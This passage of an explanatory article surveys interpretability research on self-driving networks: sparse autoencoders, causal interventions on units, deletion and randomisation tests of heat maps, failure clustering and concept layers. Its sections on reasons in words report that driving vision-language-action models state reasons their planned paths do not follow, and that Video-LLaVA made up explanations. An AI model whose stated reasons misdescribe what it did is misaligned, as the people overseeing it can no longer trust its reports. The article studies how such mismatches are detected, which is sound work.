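- toll barrier: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- shadow: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62

The top-k rule keeps only the cyclist unit. The decoder returns 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0), and the loss is 0.1² = 0.01. If the rule had kept the shadow unit instead, the loss would have been 0.44. A frame with only a shadow, (0.6, 0.8), gives scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so the rule keeps the shadow unit and the loss is zero. The autoencoder has replaced two units that had mixed meanings with three that have one meaning each.

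The autoencoder doesn't name its code units, so people usually look at the images in which a unit is most active and guess what it stands for. *Concept-SAE* (2025) calls this approach largely passive. The guess can be wrong if the unit tracks something particular to the recordings. *RoboIRS* (2026) cites work on robot-control models in which some code units stood for movements that transfer to new tasks and others for memorised episodes. In driving, a unit that looks like "red light" might be active only at one junction that the test fleet passed every day. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) prefers concepts chosen in advance because a researcher can check them against known values.

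The list of units can also be incomplete. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a set of probes without known labels and warns that it is not guaranteed to find every feature. An overturned lorry might appear in a handful of frames out of hundreds of thousands. Giving it a unit would hardly reduce the autoencoder's average loss, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the driving network cannot recognise it.

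### Present, responsive or causal

Suppose an engineer finds a unit that is active whenever the car waits at a red light. Calling it "the red-light unit" could mean that its activity is enough to tell whether the light is red, which a probe or a correlation on recorded frames can show. It could also mean that the unit responds to the light. Showing that requires comparing its activity on two images that differ only in the light's colour. The strongest meaning is that the unit causes the braking. To test this, the engineer has to change the unit's activity without changing the image and check whether the braking command changes.

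None of these claims implies the next. A unit that registers only the car's speed contains information about red lights, because cars at red lights are slow, but it won't respond if only the light's colour changes. A unit that does respond may have no effect on later layers. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) found in one example that the most active units differed considerably from those with the most influence on the chosen path's score.

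### The Purdue planner

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, by Gagvani and colleagues at Purdue University, provides evidence on all three claims for a single driving network. The planner receives one front-camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and the route intent (left, straight or right). It keeps its working state in a query, a list of 384 numbers. At the start, the query contains only the past motion and the intent. Four transformer blocks then add information from the image. From the final query, the planner generates 50 candidate paths, each five seconds long, and picks the one with the lowest predicted error.

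The planner was trained on 250,000 samples from the Waymo Open Dataset. On held-out validation recordings, its chosen path was on average 1.40 metres from the human driver's, slightly closer than those of three comparable planners (1.48 to 1.50 metres). The findings therefore concern a competent but simple network.

They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the query after each block and mainly analysed the last autoencoder. It has 384 code units, of which the top-k rule keeps 24. Autoencoders usually have more code units than the layer they describe, because superposition packs many concepts into few units. This one has only as many code units as the query has numbers, so some concepts may still have to share a unit. Of the 384 code units, 44 were never active in the 106,360 validation frames.

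#### Groups of units and the route

Gagvani and colleagues excluded units that were active in under 0.5% or over half of the frames. They linked pairs of the remaining 258 units that tended to be active in the same frames, which gave four groups of 64, 36, 34 and 27 units. Two groups corresponded to driving straight, one to left turns and one to right turns. Assigning each frame to its most active group recovered the route intent with 98.3% accuracy.

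The overall accuracy of 98.3% is less impressive than it sounds. Accuracy was 99.8% for driving straight, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. For these to combine to 98.3%, between 78% and 89% of the frames must have been straight, so always answering "straight" would also have scored in that range. More importantly, the planner receives the route intent as an input and writes it into the query before the first block. The groups show that this information is still present after the fourth block and that the autoencoder preserved it, but not that the network worked out from the road where the car was going.

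The same applies to speed. The two groups for driving straight differ mainly in the car's speed, which was about one standard deviation below average in one group and one above in the other, but the planner also receives the car's past speed. The grouping is fairly robust. A different clustering method put 94.3% of the units in the same groups, although a looser threshold for linking merged nearly all of them into one group.

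#### How much comes from the image

To separate the image from the other inputs, Gagvani and colleagues took 9,000 frames and ran each one with all three route intents and two invented histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then calculated how much of the variation in the 54,000 resulting codes came from each input:

| Source of variation | Share |
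|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Intent and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image on its own | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with intent, past motion or both | 18.5% |

The combinations matter because the same image can require different plans. Oncoming traffic, for example, matters more to a car about to turn left across it than to one going straight. About a third of the variation in the code involves the image, so the code isn't just a copy of the other inputs. The other two thirds would remain even if the image had no effect.

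These shares partly reflect the design of the test. Each route intent appeared in a third of the runs and a stopped car in half, whereas the car goes straight in most of the recorded frames, so intent varies more in the test than in real driving. Something that accounts for a small share of the variation can still have a large effect on safety. A child running into the road changes very few frames, and so contributes almost nothing to an average over 9,000.

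The edited images give more specific evidence of what the units respond to. The image editor changed 615 of 1,000 scenes, including 193 where it turned a green light red, 145 where it added a pedestrian and 46 where it added a stop sign. Only the image differed between the two versions of a scene, so any change in the units came from the image. In one scene, turning the light red strongly changed a few units, and the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop.

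Some edits changed more than they should have. In one failed example, the editor added a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and removed parked cars. Any of these changes could have affected the code. In another failed example, a clearly visible stop sign barely shortened the planned path.

#### Turning units up by hand

For the causal test, Gagvani and colleagues raised one code unit at a time, decoded the altered code into a new query and let the planner choose a path from it. For each unit, they used the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active and raised its activity by up to about twice its normal spread. Unit 137 had the most reliable effect on braking. Raising it increased planned braking in all 64 scenes, by an average of 0.715 standard deviations.

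Because the image stayed the same, this is causal evidence. The result is harder to interpret because unit 137 belongs to the group for driving straight at high speed. An engineer who named the unit after that group would have called it a unit for fast driving and would not have expected it to brake the car.

This happens with many units. For 270 units, Gagvani and colleagues compared the natural correlation between the unit's activity and braking with the effect on braking of raising that activity by hand. The two had the same sign for only 56.7% of units. For the other 117 or so, the correlation gave the wrong direction for the unit's effect. For the curvature of the path, the signs agreed for 40.3% of units, below the 50% expected by chance.

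Gagvani and colleagues also checked whether units that respond to stop-inducing edits cause braking. If a unit becomes more active when a light turns red, raising its activity by hand should make the planner brake harder. If it becomes less active, raising it should reduce braking. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of interventions. The size of a unit's response correlated positively with the size of its braking effect, as they expected, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.172) and accounted for only about 3% of the variation in braking. An engineer can therefore predict very little about a unit's effect on braking from its response to a red light.

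Even for unit 137, raising the unit shows only that it can produce braking, not that it did so in any recorded scene. Testing that would mean switching the unit off in a scene where the planner brakes and seeing whether the braking stops. Gagvani and colleagues only raised units, and they note that lowering them need not simply have the opposite effect. If two units are each enough to brake the car, switching off just one will not stop the braking, so the test would miss its role, just as occlusion missed the shadow beside the vehicle.

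#### A practical use for the code

Gagvani and colleagues also used the code to improve the planner. They kept the planner frozen and trained a small adapter to correct each candidate path's score, using the code, the path and the original score. This reduced the average path error of 1.40 metres by 3.44%, or just under 5 centimetres. The average rank of the chosen path among the 50 candidates, where 1 is closest to the human's, improved from 16.7 to 15.6.

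In one control, an adapter that received the raw query activity instead of the code achieved 2.74%, or 80% of the gain. In another, an adapter whose encoder started from random numbers and was trained only to correct scores achieved 2.86%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from adding an adapter at all, and the sparse code adds about one centimetre. Even that centimetre would show only that the code is a convenient input for another network, not that its units have meanings a person could name.

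Gagvani and colleagues ran all of these tests open-loop, so changing unit 137 never made a car brake, in simulation or on a road. If raising a unit makes the planner slow the car, the next frame will show a different scene and a lower speed, and both will change the code again. Nobody has measured whether the effect on braking would then persist or cancel itself out.

### Other driving and robot networks

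Jeon and colleagues looked for the future positions of other vehicles, a concept that matters directly to braking. Their networks received positions and a map instead of camera images. The probes predicted where each vehicle would be one to four seconds later on a grid of 64 squares. They predicted these positions better from the internal activations of a network trained to imitate human drivers than from the raw input, and the advantage grew with the amount of training data before levelling off.

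Before collisions in simulation, the signal for the nearby vehicle became clear only in the last second. That is late, since a car one second from collision in the earlier braking example needed almost all of its tyres' grip on dry asphalt. A network trained by trial and error in simulation showed a similar pattern, although it crashed too rarely for a firm conclusion. The probes could easily miss an early sign that a car was drifting into the lane, because the grid's squares are 12.5 metres wide, more than three motorway lanes.

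Jeon and colleagues then altered the network's internal prediction for one vehicle, by adding the probe's direction for a different future position, and checked whether the plan for the network's own car changed. It did in 36 of 59 cases for the imitating network, 37 of 58 for the one trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for a third network that predicts paths. This is evidence that the prediction affects the plan, but only as far as a later layer, because they read the plan with another probe and did not let the altered network drive. Most of the 181 cases tested whether the plan reacted to an invented conflict. Only 34 tested whether correcting a wrong prediction improved the plan, which is what an engineer would want to know before using the method for repairs.

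In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) changed the output of networks that forecast the paths of road users. They built a control vector for speed from the differences in the networks' activity between fast and slow road users. Adding the vector to the activity raised or lowered the forecast speed, almost in proportion to the vector's strength (a correlation of 0.988). Building the vector with a sparse autoencoder raised the correlation only to 0.993.

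Even a vector with such a clear effect can be mislabelled. Taş and Wagner built another vector, pointing from pedestrians to vehicles, and found that it was only 10.9 degrees from the speed vector. An angle of 0 would mean the same direction, and 90 would mean no relation. They had expected the overlap because vehicles usually move faster than pedestrians. But an engineer who used the vehicle vector to test whether a network treats vehicles differently would mostly be testing its response to speed. The autoencoder did not separate the two vectors, but reduced the angle between them to 7.8 degrees.

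A model can also have information without using it. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, tested six models that answer questions about images and are small enough to fit on a car's computer. They made pairs of pictures in CARLA that differed in one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was there or which way the pedestrian faced. Probes could detect whether a pedestrian was there from the middle of the image-processing part to the last layer, but often could not detect which way the pedestrian faced. In some cases, the probe read the right answer from the model's activity while the model itself gave the wrong one. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. They call it a perceptual failure when the probe can't find the information either. Better image processing wouldn't fix a cognitive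 failure, because the model already has the information. The study did not test these models on driving.

Driving models that write out their reasoning show the same mismatch between what they write and the path they plan. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gives examples in which a small sideways shift in the text describing the car's past motion made the planned path swerve, while the written reasoning stayed correct. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no statistical relationship between how well models reasoned in words about cause and effect and how well their planned paths reflected it.

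Some of the best evidence that internal directions can control a moving machine comes from robot arms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They found directions for concepts such as speed, and strengthening these directions changed how the models behaved, one in simulation and the other on a physical arm. Unlike the planner tests at Purdue, the test on the arm was closed-loop. Mistakes are more dangerous with a car in traffic than with an arm in a laboratory, and none of these studies has yet repeated the experiment on a car.

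An engineer who had worked out what a network's units stand for would have to find, name and test them again after every software update. Autoencoders trained on separate models each learn their own set of features, as *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points out for vision-language-action models, including its own. If the Purdue planner were retrained, unit 137 of a new autoencoder could stand for something else, and the braking might depend on several units instead of one.

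## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it describes the model, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. People can judge plausibility by looking at a heat map, but they have to test the map against the network to judge its faithfulness.

Engineers cannot check an explanation against what the network relied on, because if they already knew that, they would not need the explanation. Each test therefore checks for something that should follow if the explanation is faithful. Unfaithful explanations sometimes pass too, so engineers need to know what each test can miss.

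### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing a heat map by replacing the trained network's weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change completely. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which reviews such tests for a study of breast scans, reports that Adebayo and colleagues showed heat-map methods can be insensitive to the weights or to the labels in the training data.

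This kind of failure is hard to notice in driving because lane lines, kerbs and the outlines of cars are among the strongest edges in a road scene. A method that only traces edges will highlight them for any network, and the result will look like a good explanation.

Researchers often test explanations by randomising the network in steps, starting at the output and working back. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that its heat maps passed this test, because they faded to a nearly uniform field that no longer highlighted the hand once the output layer and the final stage were random.

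VisualBackProp, the method behind the PilotNet heat maps, uses only the convolutional layers, so part of the result can be predicted without an experiment. If engineers randomised PilotNet's three fully connected layers, the steering would become arbitrary, but the heat map would stay exactly the same.

A method can pass the test and still produce a wrong map. If we took a method that passes and swapped the scores it gives the vehicle and the shadow, the incorrect map would still pass because it would change with the model's weights.

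### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test covers the image bit by bit, starting with the parts the heat map scores highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should change quickly.

The braking formula from earlier, min(1, 2v + 0.5s), shows the calculation. The vehicle evidence v is 0.8 and the shadow evidence s is 0.4. Suppose the image consists of ten equal patches. Four show the vehicle and supply 0.2 of v each, two show the shadow and supply 0.2 of s each, and the other four supply nothing. One heat map ranks the vehicle patches first and the shadow second, and another ranks the shadow first. The braking command then falls as follows:

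| Patches covered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shadow first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Researchers usually summarise the curve by the area under it, where u is the share of the image covered:

deletion area = ∫₀¹ f(u) du

A smaller area is better. The area is 0.34 for the first map and 0.47 for the second. Covering the patches in random order gives 0.70 on average, so even the map that ranks the shadow above the vehicle scores better than random. A single area is hard to interpret without a comparison.

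An insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a larger area under the curve is better (0.87 and 0.74 for the two maps). The two tests can rank methods differently. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion tended to favour broad maps, so it uses the test only as a supplement.

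Steering needs extra care because the command can be zero. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), which evaluates networks that check whether a driver's eyes are open, divides the deletion curve by the original output to make images comparable. For steering on a straight road, the divisor would be roughly zero. Covering the left lane line may also turn the wheel one way, and then covering the right one may turn it back, so the curve can end where it began. It makes more sense to plot the absolute change in the command and look at the whole curve.

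A more general problem is that covering pixels creates images unlike those the network was trained on. Suppose each grey patch looks enough like the back of a van to add 0.1 to v. The command then stays at 1 however many patches the engineer covers, and the correct map gets an area of 1, the worst possible. Conversely, if the network releases the brake because the picture has become so strange, the drop improves the map's score even though covering almost any part of the picture would have caused it.

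One remedy is to fill the gaps left by removed pixels with blur, or with content that keeps the image closer to real ones, as a method called ROAD does. *Saliency-R1* (2026) reports results after changing 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels, and at these levels the deletion images still show most of the original picture. Hooker and colleagues removed the high-scoring pixels and then retrained the network so that it was used to such images. They found that several attribution methods did hardly better than random rankings. But retraining produces a different network, which may learn to rely on whatever cues remain. The result therefore shows how much information the removed pixels held for the task, rather than how much the original network used them.

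*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that even a good insertion or deletion score does not show whether the altered image produces the output by the same internal process as the original. For example, a network might brake for three vehicle patches on a grey background through a process it never uses in traffic.

Scores also do not carry over from one set of roads to another. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) applied deletion tests to a pedestrian detector on two driving datasets, PIE and JAAD. The scores depended on how strongly the detector had responded before anything was deleted. When responses of matched strength were compared, the explanations still scored worse on PIE in the middle of the strength range, although the detector and the explanation method were the same.

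### Four explanation methods on three driving models

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues used deletion curves to compare explanations of end-to-end driving models. They are a different group from the one that tested world models. They trained three networks on 500 two-frame clips to predict whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right, but the networks did not control a car.

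Three of the explanation methods scored pixels: plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. The fourth scored whole objects, such as a vehicle or a lane line, by covering each one's box and measuring how much the prediction changed. To compare them fairly, the researchers covered the same share of the image for each method, up to 60%, and measured how closely the predictions still matched the originals. Five licensed drivers also rated how convincing the heat maps were, from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the results for the networks LRCN-18, LRCN-50 and 3D-CNN, in that order:

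| Explanation | Area under the curve (lower is better) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Whole objects | 30.9 / 40.0 / 33.4 | 4.20 / 3.52 / 3.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.0 / 42.2 / 39.0 | 3.31 / 2.74 / 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.1 / 47.3 / 38.6 | 3.25 / 2.91 / 3.20 |
| Plain gradients | 44.3 / 46.4 / 39.4 | 3.43 / 2.99 / 3.24 |

The object method scored best on both measures for all three networks, but its lead in the deletion test is partly due to an overlap, which Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues acknowledge. The method finds important objects by covering them, and the test then covers them again. The method's lead over integrated gradients on the first network is also small. Dividing the areas by 60 gives an average match of about 0.52 against 0.53.

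The ratings have a similar weakness. Covering a large box tends to change the prediction more than covering a small one, and objects with large boxes are usually close to the car, so the method favours objects that drivers would pick anyway.

The results for the pixel methods show why ratings cannot replace a faithfulness test. The drivers preferred plain gradients to the other two methods for every network, but plain gradients had the worst area of the three for two networks and the second worst for the other. For LRCN-50, integrated gradients had the best area and the lowest rating. The differences in ratings are small and come from five people, but they don't suggest that people can recognise the more faithful map by looking at it.

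### Planted cues, agreement and stability

An engineer can establish part of what a correct explanation should show by planting a cue in the training data. For example, the engineer could paste a small yellow square into the corner of every training frame in which the driver braked, train a network on these frames, and then run it on new frames with and without the square. If the braking command changes, the network uses the square, and a faithful heat map should highlight it. This test is necessary because the network may have ignored the square if brake lights ahead predicted the braking just as well.

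The OCTET study planted a more realistic cue, using a flawed "turn right" classifier that also responded to cars on the left. A yellow square is easier to highlight than a reflection on a wet road, so a method may find the square and miss the reflection. The engineer also knows only about the cue that was planted. If the map highlights a lorry ahead as well as the square, the engineer can't tell from this test whether the model used the lorry too.

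Agreement between methods is weak evidence when they can fail in the same way. For the capped braking command, plain gradients and Grad-CAM both assign no importance to the vehicle or the shadow, because both depend on the same gradients, which are zero. If integrated gradients and a test with the object painted out both identified the same lorry as important, that would be stronger evidence, because those methods can fail in different ways. Disagreement doesn't prove that a method is wrong, because correct methods can measure different things.

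Another check is whether the heat map stays nearly the same between video frames a tenth of a second apart, when the scene hardly changes. An accurate heat map can fail this check because of what its method measures. Suppose the vehicle evidence rises from 0.39 to 0.41 between two frames, with the shadow at 0.4. The braking command rises from 0.98 to 1. The gradients drop from 2 and 0.5 to zero, so the gradient heat map goes blank, while the occlusion score for the shadow only falls from 0.20 to 0.18. Both methods are accurate in both frames.

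A map that always highlights the middle of the road would pass any stability test, but it could still be false. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, the most stable method was based on gradients, while a method that altered regions of the image did best on the deletion test of faithfulness. Checking stability is mainly useful for spotting when single frames are unreliable. If the map changes sharply while the image and the command barely change, an engineer should not base a diagnosis on either frame alone.

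### Grad-CAM and unused road edges

One criticism of heat maps in driving is that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights road edges that the driving network never used. Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025) repeat this as a research finding in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, but they did not test it themselves, and the survey they cite is also a secondary source. They do not specify the network, frames or measurement, so the claim is better treated as a hypothesis.

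A Grad-CAM heat map may highlight a road edge that the model ignores, because Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for the whole image. Suppose a feature map responds to long edges and has an activity of 1 at both the lane line and the road edge. The later layers use the lane line (gradient 0.8) and ignore the road edge (gradient 0). If these are the only two positions, the average gradient is 0.4, and the heat map shows 0.4 at both.

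To test the claim on a real network, an engineer would repaint the road edge in frames where Grad-CAM highlights it and see whether the steering changes. On a lane without markings, the road edge may be what the network should follow, so a highlight there is not in itself an error.

### Attention maps

Attention weights need the same tests as heat maps, because a region's contribution is its weight multiplied by its content. If a patch of sky has a weight of 0.7 and content worth 0.01 towards braking, and a lorry ahead has a weight of 0.3 and content worth 2, the sky contributes 0.007 and the lorry 0.6. The lorry would contribute far more to braking even though the attention map would be brightest in the sky.

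Information can also reach the output without passing through the attention map. In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) worked on this problem at Waymo with ChauffeurNet, a planner whose input is a drawing of the scene from above. Adding an ordinary attention layer made the planner less accurate and produced maps that marked almost everything of possible interest. They then passed the attended information through a narrow bottleneck. The maps became much sparser, often marking particular vehicles, and accuracy improved slightly.

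Compressing the road layout in the same way either blurred the maps again or made the planner worse, so Kim and Bansal gave the planner that information through a separate branch. The attention map therefore can't show how much the planner relied on what came through this branch. A sparse map is easier to read, but an engineer would still have to delete the highlighted vehicle from the input and check whether the planned path changes. (These maps are also part of the trained design and not post-hoc explanations.)

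### Reasons in words

A sentence such as "slowing for the pedestrian" is easier to understand than a heat map, but also easier to make up. Atakishiyev and colleagues demonstrated this with Video-LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about videos. They gave it six driving clips of 4 to 12 seconds, three real and three simulated.

The model gave sensible answers to ordinary questions about the real clips. In one simulated clip the car was turning right, but when asked why it was turning left, the model answered that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic. Another misleading question led the model to report a red light in a scene with no traffic light. In the last clip the car drove through a red light, and the model's explanation was that the light had turned green.

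Six hand-picked clips show that such failures happen, but not how often. A more basic limitation is that Video-LLaVA took no part in the driving and had no access to whatever controlled the cars, so even its sensible answers were only guesses about why a car might behave that way. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest training such models on misleading questions, or having them withhold an answer when they cannot give a sound one. Either change could make the answers more accurate about the scene, but not about the driving model.

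Vision-language-action models may still have this problem, even though one system takes in the camera images, writes a reason and plans the path. Patapati and colleagues argue that producing the action and the reason in the same pass removes potential mismatches, but *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, describes why mismatches may remain. In some designs, the text and the path both come from the same visual features, and the path does not depend on the text. Designers have a motive for this, since long reasoning takes too much time in traffic. Even where the path can depend on the text, training may teach the model to plan the path from the images without using the text.

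A faithful reason should both match the model's planned path and affect it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, by Manalu and colleagues, tests both in four models. To test whether the reasoning affected the path, they kept the images fixed, edited the model's own reasoning and let it plan again. Some edits reversed the stated decision or replaced it with one from another scene. Others deleted the text or replaced it with dots. Since any change of wording might shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They then divided the result by how far the path moved when they blanked the camera images.

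In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of reasoning affected the path more than its content did. Deleting the reasoning or replacing it with dots moved the path by 15.7% of the camera effect on average, while changing its meaning moved the path by 3.3%. On one dataset, giving AutoVLA a decision from another scene moved its path by about one centimetre more than a paraphrase did. Meaning had a larger effect in NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, where changing the decision moved the path by 14% to 19% of the camera effect, or up to 0.64 metres on average.

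The matching test ranked the models in almost the opposite order. When a model's reasoning included a move to the left or right, Manalu and colleagues checked whether its path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its reasoning in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance, and the older Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121.

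A high match therefore does not show that the reason produced the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may well determine both the reason and the path. The low figures for Alpamayo also need some caution, because its reasons often describe a slight nudge, which a bend can hide if the side is measured from the car's starting direction. A bend with a radius of 500 metres moves the endpoint 10 metres sideways over 100 metres, far more than any nudge.

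For three of the models, Manalu and colleagues also removed the object named in the reason from the camera images. The new reasoning never treated the object as still present, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre that the new reasoning described.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested whether models' planned paths matched their stated reasoning. They collected a thousand recorded scenarios of rare situations, such as road closures, accidents and construction sites, because in ordinary driving almost any reason fits almost any path. They used a small classifier to extract the steering and acceleration actions from each model's text, then compared these with the planned path. Depending on the model, all the stated actions matched the path in only 3% to 50% of scenarios.

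This criterion is strict, since each text yields four actions and a single mismatch counts as a failure. Alpamayo 2, for example, carried out all four stated actions in 14% of scenarios, but carried out 56% of its stated actions on average. It also planned the best paths of all the models tested, so good driving is not evidence that a model's stated reasons are faithful.

When text and path disagreed, the text usually contained the better plan. Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of how a car moves to convert the stated actions into a path, which typically scored higher than the path the driving model had planned. The scores, which compare paths with reference manoeuvres, are only a rough guide to how the car would have driven, since their correlation with closed-loop results was 0.59 on a set of simulated drives. The researchers also garbled the reasoning into nonsense, which affected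 the planning only weakly. A written reason can therefore describe a good plan without accurately explaining why the car did what it did.

Checking for such mismatches automatically is hard because, as *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains, the reason usually refers to things in the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates. To compare "keep clear of the parked van" with the path, a program has to work out where the van is.

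### Using an explanation that may be wrong

An explanation that has passed none of these tests can still help if someone uses it to choose an experiment and then runs it. Suppose a car brakes for no visible reason and an engineer has ten equally likely causes in the image to check. If the engineer paints out one at a time and reruns the network, finding the cause takes 5.5 attempts on average. If a heat map picks the right one 40% of the time, testing its pick first lowers the average to 4.0. If the map is no better than chance, the average stays at 5.5, and the engineer loses only the time it took to draw the map.

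The evidence in such a case comes from the rerun, and would be just as good if the idea had come from a complaint or a hunch. This is a fair defence of heat maps in debugging, where tests are easy to run and a wrong guess does little harm. It assumes that the true cause is among the candidates and that the engineer keeps testing even when the first map looks convincing. The drivers' ratings of plain gradients suggest that the second assumption is risky.

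The defence does not cover explanations that people use without a further test. A driver who reads on the dashboard that the car is slowing for a pedestrian cannot run the network again with the pedestrian removed. An assessor who finds heat maps in a safety case has a similar problem unless the manufacturer supplies the tests too. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* recommends checking the quality of explanations separately for each domain where the system will operate before using them as safety evidence. On that advice, heat maps that passed on dry motorways in daylight would need new tests before being used for city streets at night.

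## Have explanations found faults that engineers could repair?

An engineer who acts on an explanation can find out whether it was any use, because the car either drives better afterwards or it doesn't. The work follows a loop:

1. Observe a failure and record when it happens.
2. Use the explanation to form a hypothesis about the cause.
3. Change the suspected cause, leave everything else alone, and check whether the failure goes away.
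4. Repair the network, its inputs or its training data.
5. Test again, for the old failure and for new ones.

In an example with invented numbers, a car brakes needlessly on 30 of 1,000 passes under motorway bridges. Heat maps highlight the edge of the bridge's shadow. The engineers paint the shadow out of the 30 recordings and rerun the network, and the braking disappears in 27. When they paint over a patch of plain road of the same size, it disappears in only 2, so the shadow is a cause in most of these cases. They add recordings of bridge shadows to the training data, retrain the network, and count no false braking in 1,000 new passes. By the rule of three, the rate is now below 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

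The engineers still have to check whether the repair caused new faults. The easiest way for a network to ignore shadows is to ignore all dark shapes, so they should also test it on dark cars stopped under bridges. The original fault may also have vanished by chance, since Codevilla and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data can drive quite differently. A careful team would retrain the network several times with the bridge recordings and several times with the same amount of ordinary driving instead, then compare the two groups.

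Few of the examples so far went from finding a fault to repairing it and testing the result. Jacob and colleagues found that a gleam on a building could flip a classifier's decision. Because their method works by changing the image, it gave them both a hypothesis and an intervention, but they did not repair the classifier. Codevilla and colleagues did go from stuck cars to a partial fix for the inertia problem and a new test in simulation, but they did so without a post-hoc explanation.

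### Sorting failures by their heat maps

An engineer can't investigate thousands of failures separately and first needs to know which ones share a cause. HUDD, a tool from the University of Luxembourg, groups failures by their heat maps. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) introduced the method, and *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) describes the finished tool.

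HUDD starts from the test images that a network got wrong. For each image it uses layer-wise relevance propagation to draw a heat map for every internal layer as well as for the pixels. Suppose one layer has three units, and four failing images produce these relevance scores:

- image 1: (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)
- image 2: (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)
- image 3: (0.1, 0.1, 0.8)
- image 4: (0.1, 0.2, 0.7)

The distance between images 1 and 2 is 0.14 (the square root of 0.1² + 0.1²), and so is the distance between images 3 and 4. All the other distances are between 0.85 and 0.99. A clustering program that starts with every image on its own and keeps merging the closest groups will therefore form two pairs. It pairs images 1 and 2 because the network reached both wrong answers through the same units. Comparing their pixels might not have paired them, since they may show different roads in different weather.

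*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) explains that HUDD repeats the clustering for every layer and keeps the layer that gives the tightest groups. An engineer then looks through each group to identify what its images have in common, for example a low sun behind the object. Each group represents a situation in which the network is likely to fail. As safety standards require, the engineer can then estimate how often that situation occurs and how much harm it could do, and decide what to do about it.

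HUDD also uses the groups to choose new training images for the repair. It searches a pool of unlabelled images for those that resemble a group, and people label only these before the network trains on them. If 2,000 images in a pool of 100,000 resemble the failures, people label 2,000 instead of all 100,000.

Fahmy and colleagues report that HUDD found all the distinct root causes of errors in networks from the automotive domain, and that its retraining improved accuracy more than existing approaches did. The 2020 paper, which covers both simulated and real images, concludes more cautiously that the images in a group share characteristics that are "plausible causes for errors".

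The careful version is the better description, because HUDD goes from hypothesis to repair without an intervention to test the hypothesis. If most of the backlit images also show wet roads, the engineer may blame the sun when reflections caused the failures. Retraining could still work, since the new images would probably be both backlit and wet. But the safety analysis would be wrong, because it would count sunny evenings instead of rain. To confirm that they have found every cause, engineers need a list of the true causes, which they have for planted faults but not for a network in service. HUDD would also miss any situation absent from the test images, because there would be no failures to group.

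HUDD therefore skips the third step of the loop, and its final test measures accuracy on images rather than driving. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* later uses HUDD's heat maps as one way of turning failing images into numbers before clustering them.

### A concept layer on a real car

With HUDD, a person names each group once the failures have happened. CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) attaches names in advance and displays them while the car drives. Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the automated-driving company Motional published it in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. Both institutions describe the tests, Motional in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) and MIT in MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

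Their planner learned from human driving by inverse reinforcement learning. This method works backwards from the paths people chose to a reward, meaning a score that ranks such paths above the alternatives. The planner's last layer calculates the reward. Kenny and colleagues took that layer out and put two new ones in its place:

earlier layers → concept scores → new reward → chosen path

The concept classifier turns the activity of the earlier layers into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", which the new reward layer then uses. Kenny and colleagues trained these two new layers together, the classifier to match concept labels and the reward layer to match driving decisions, and left the rest of the network unchanged. According to MIT News, the training set had 130 million scenes, each with several labelled concepts.

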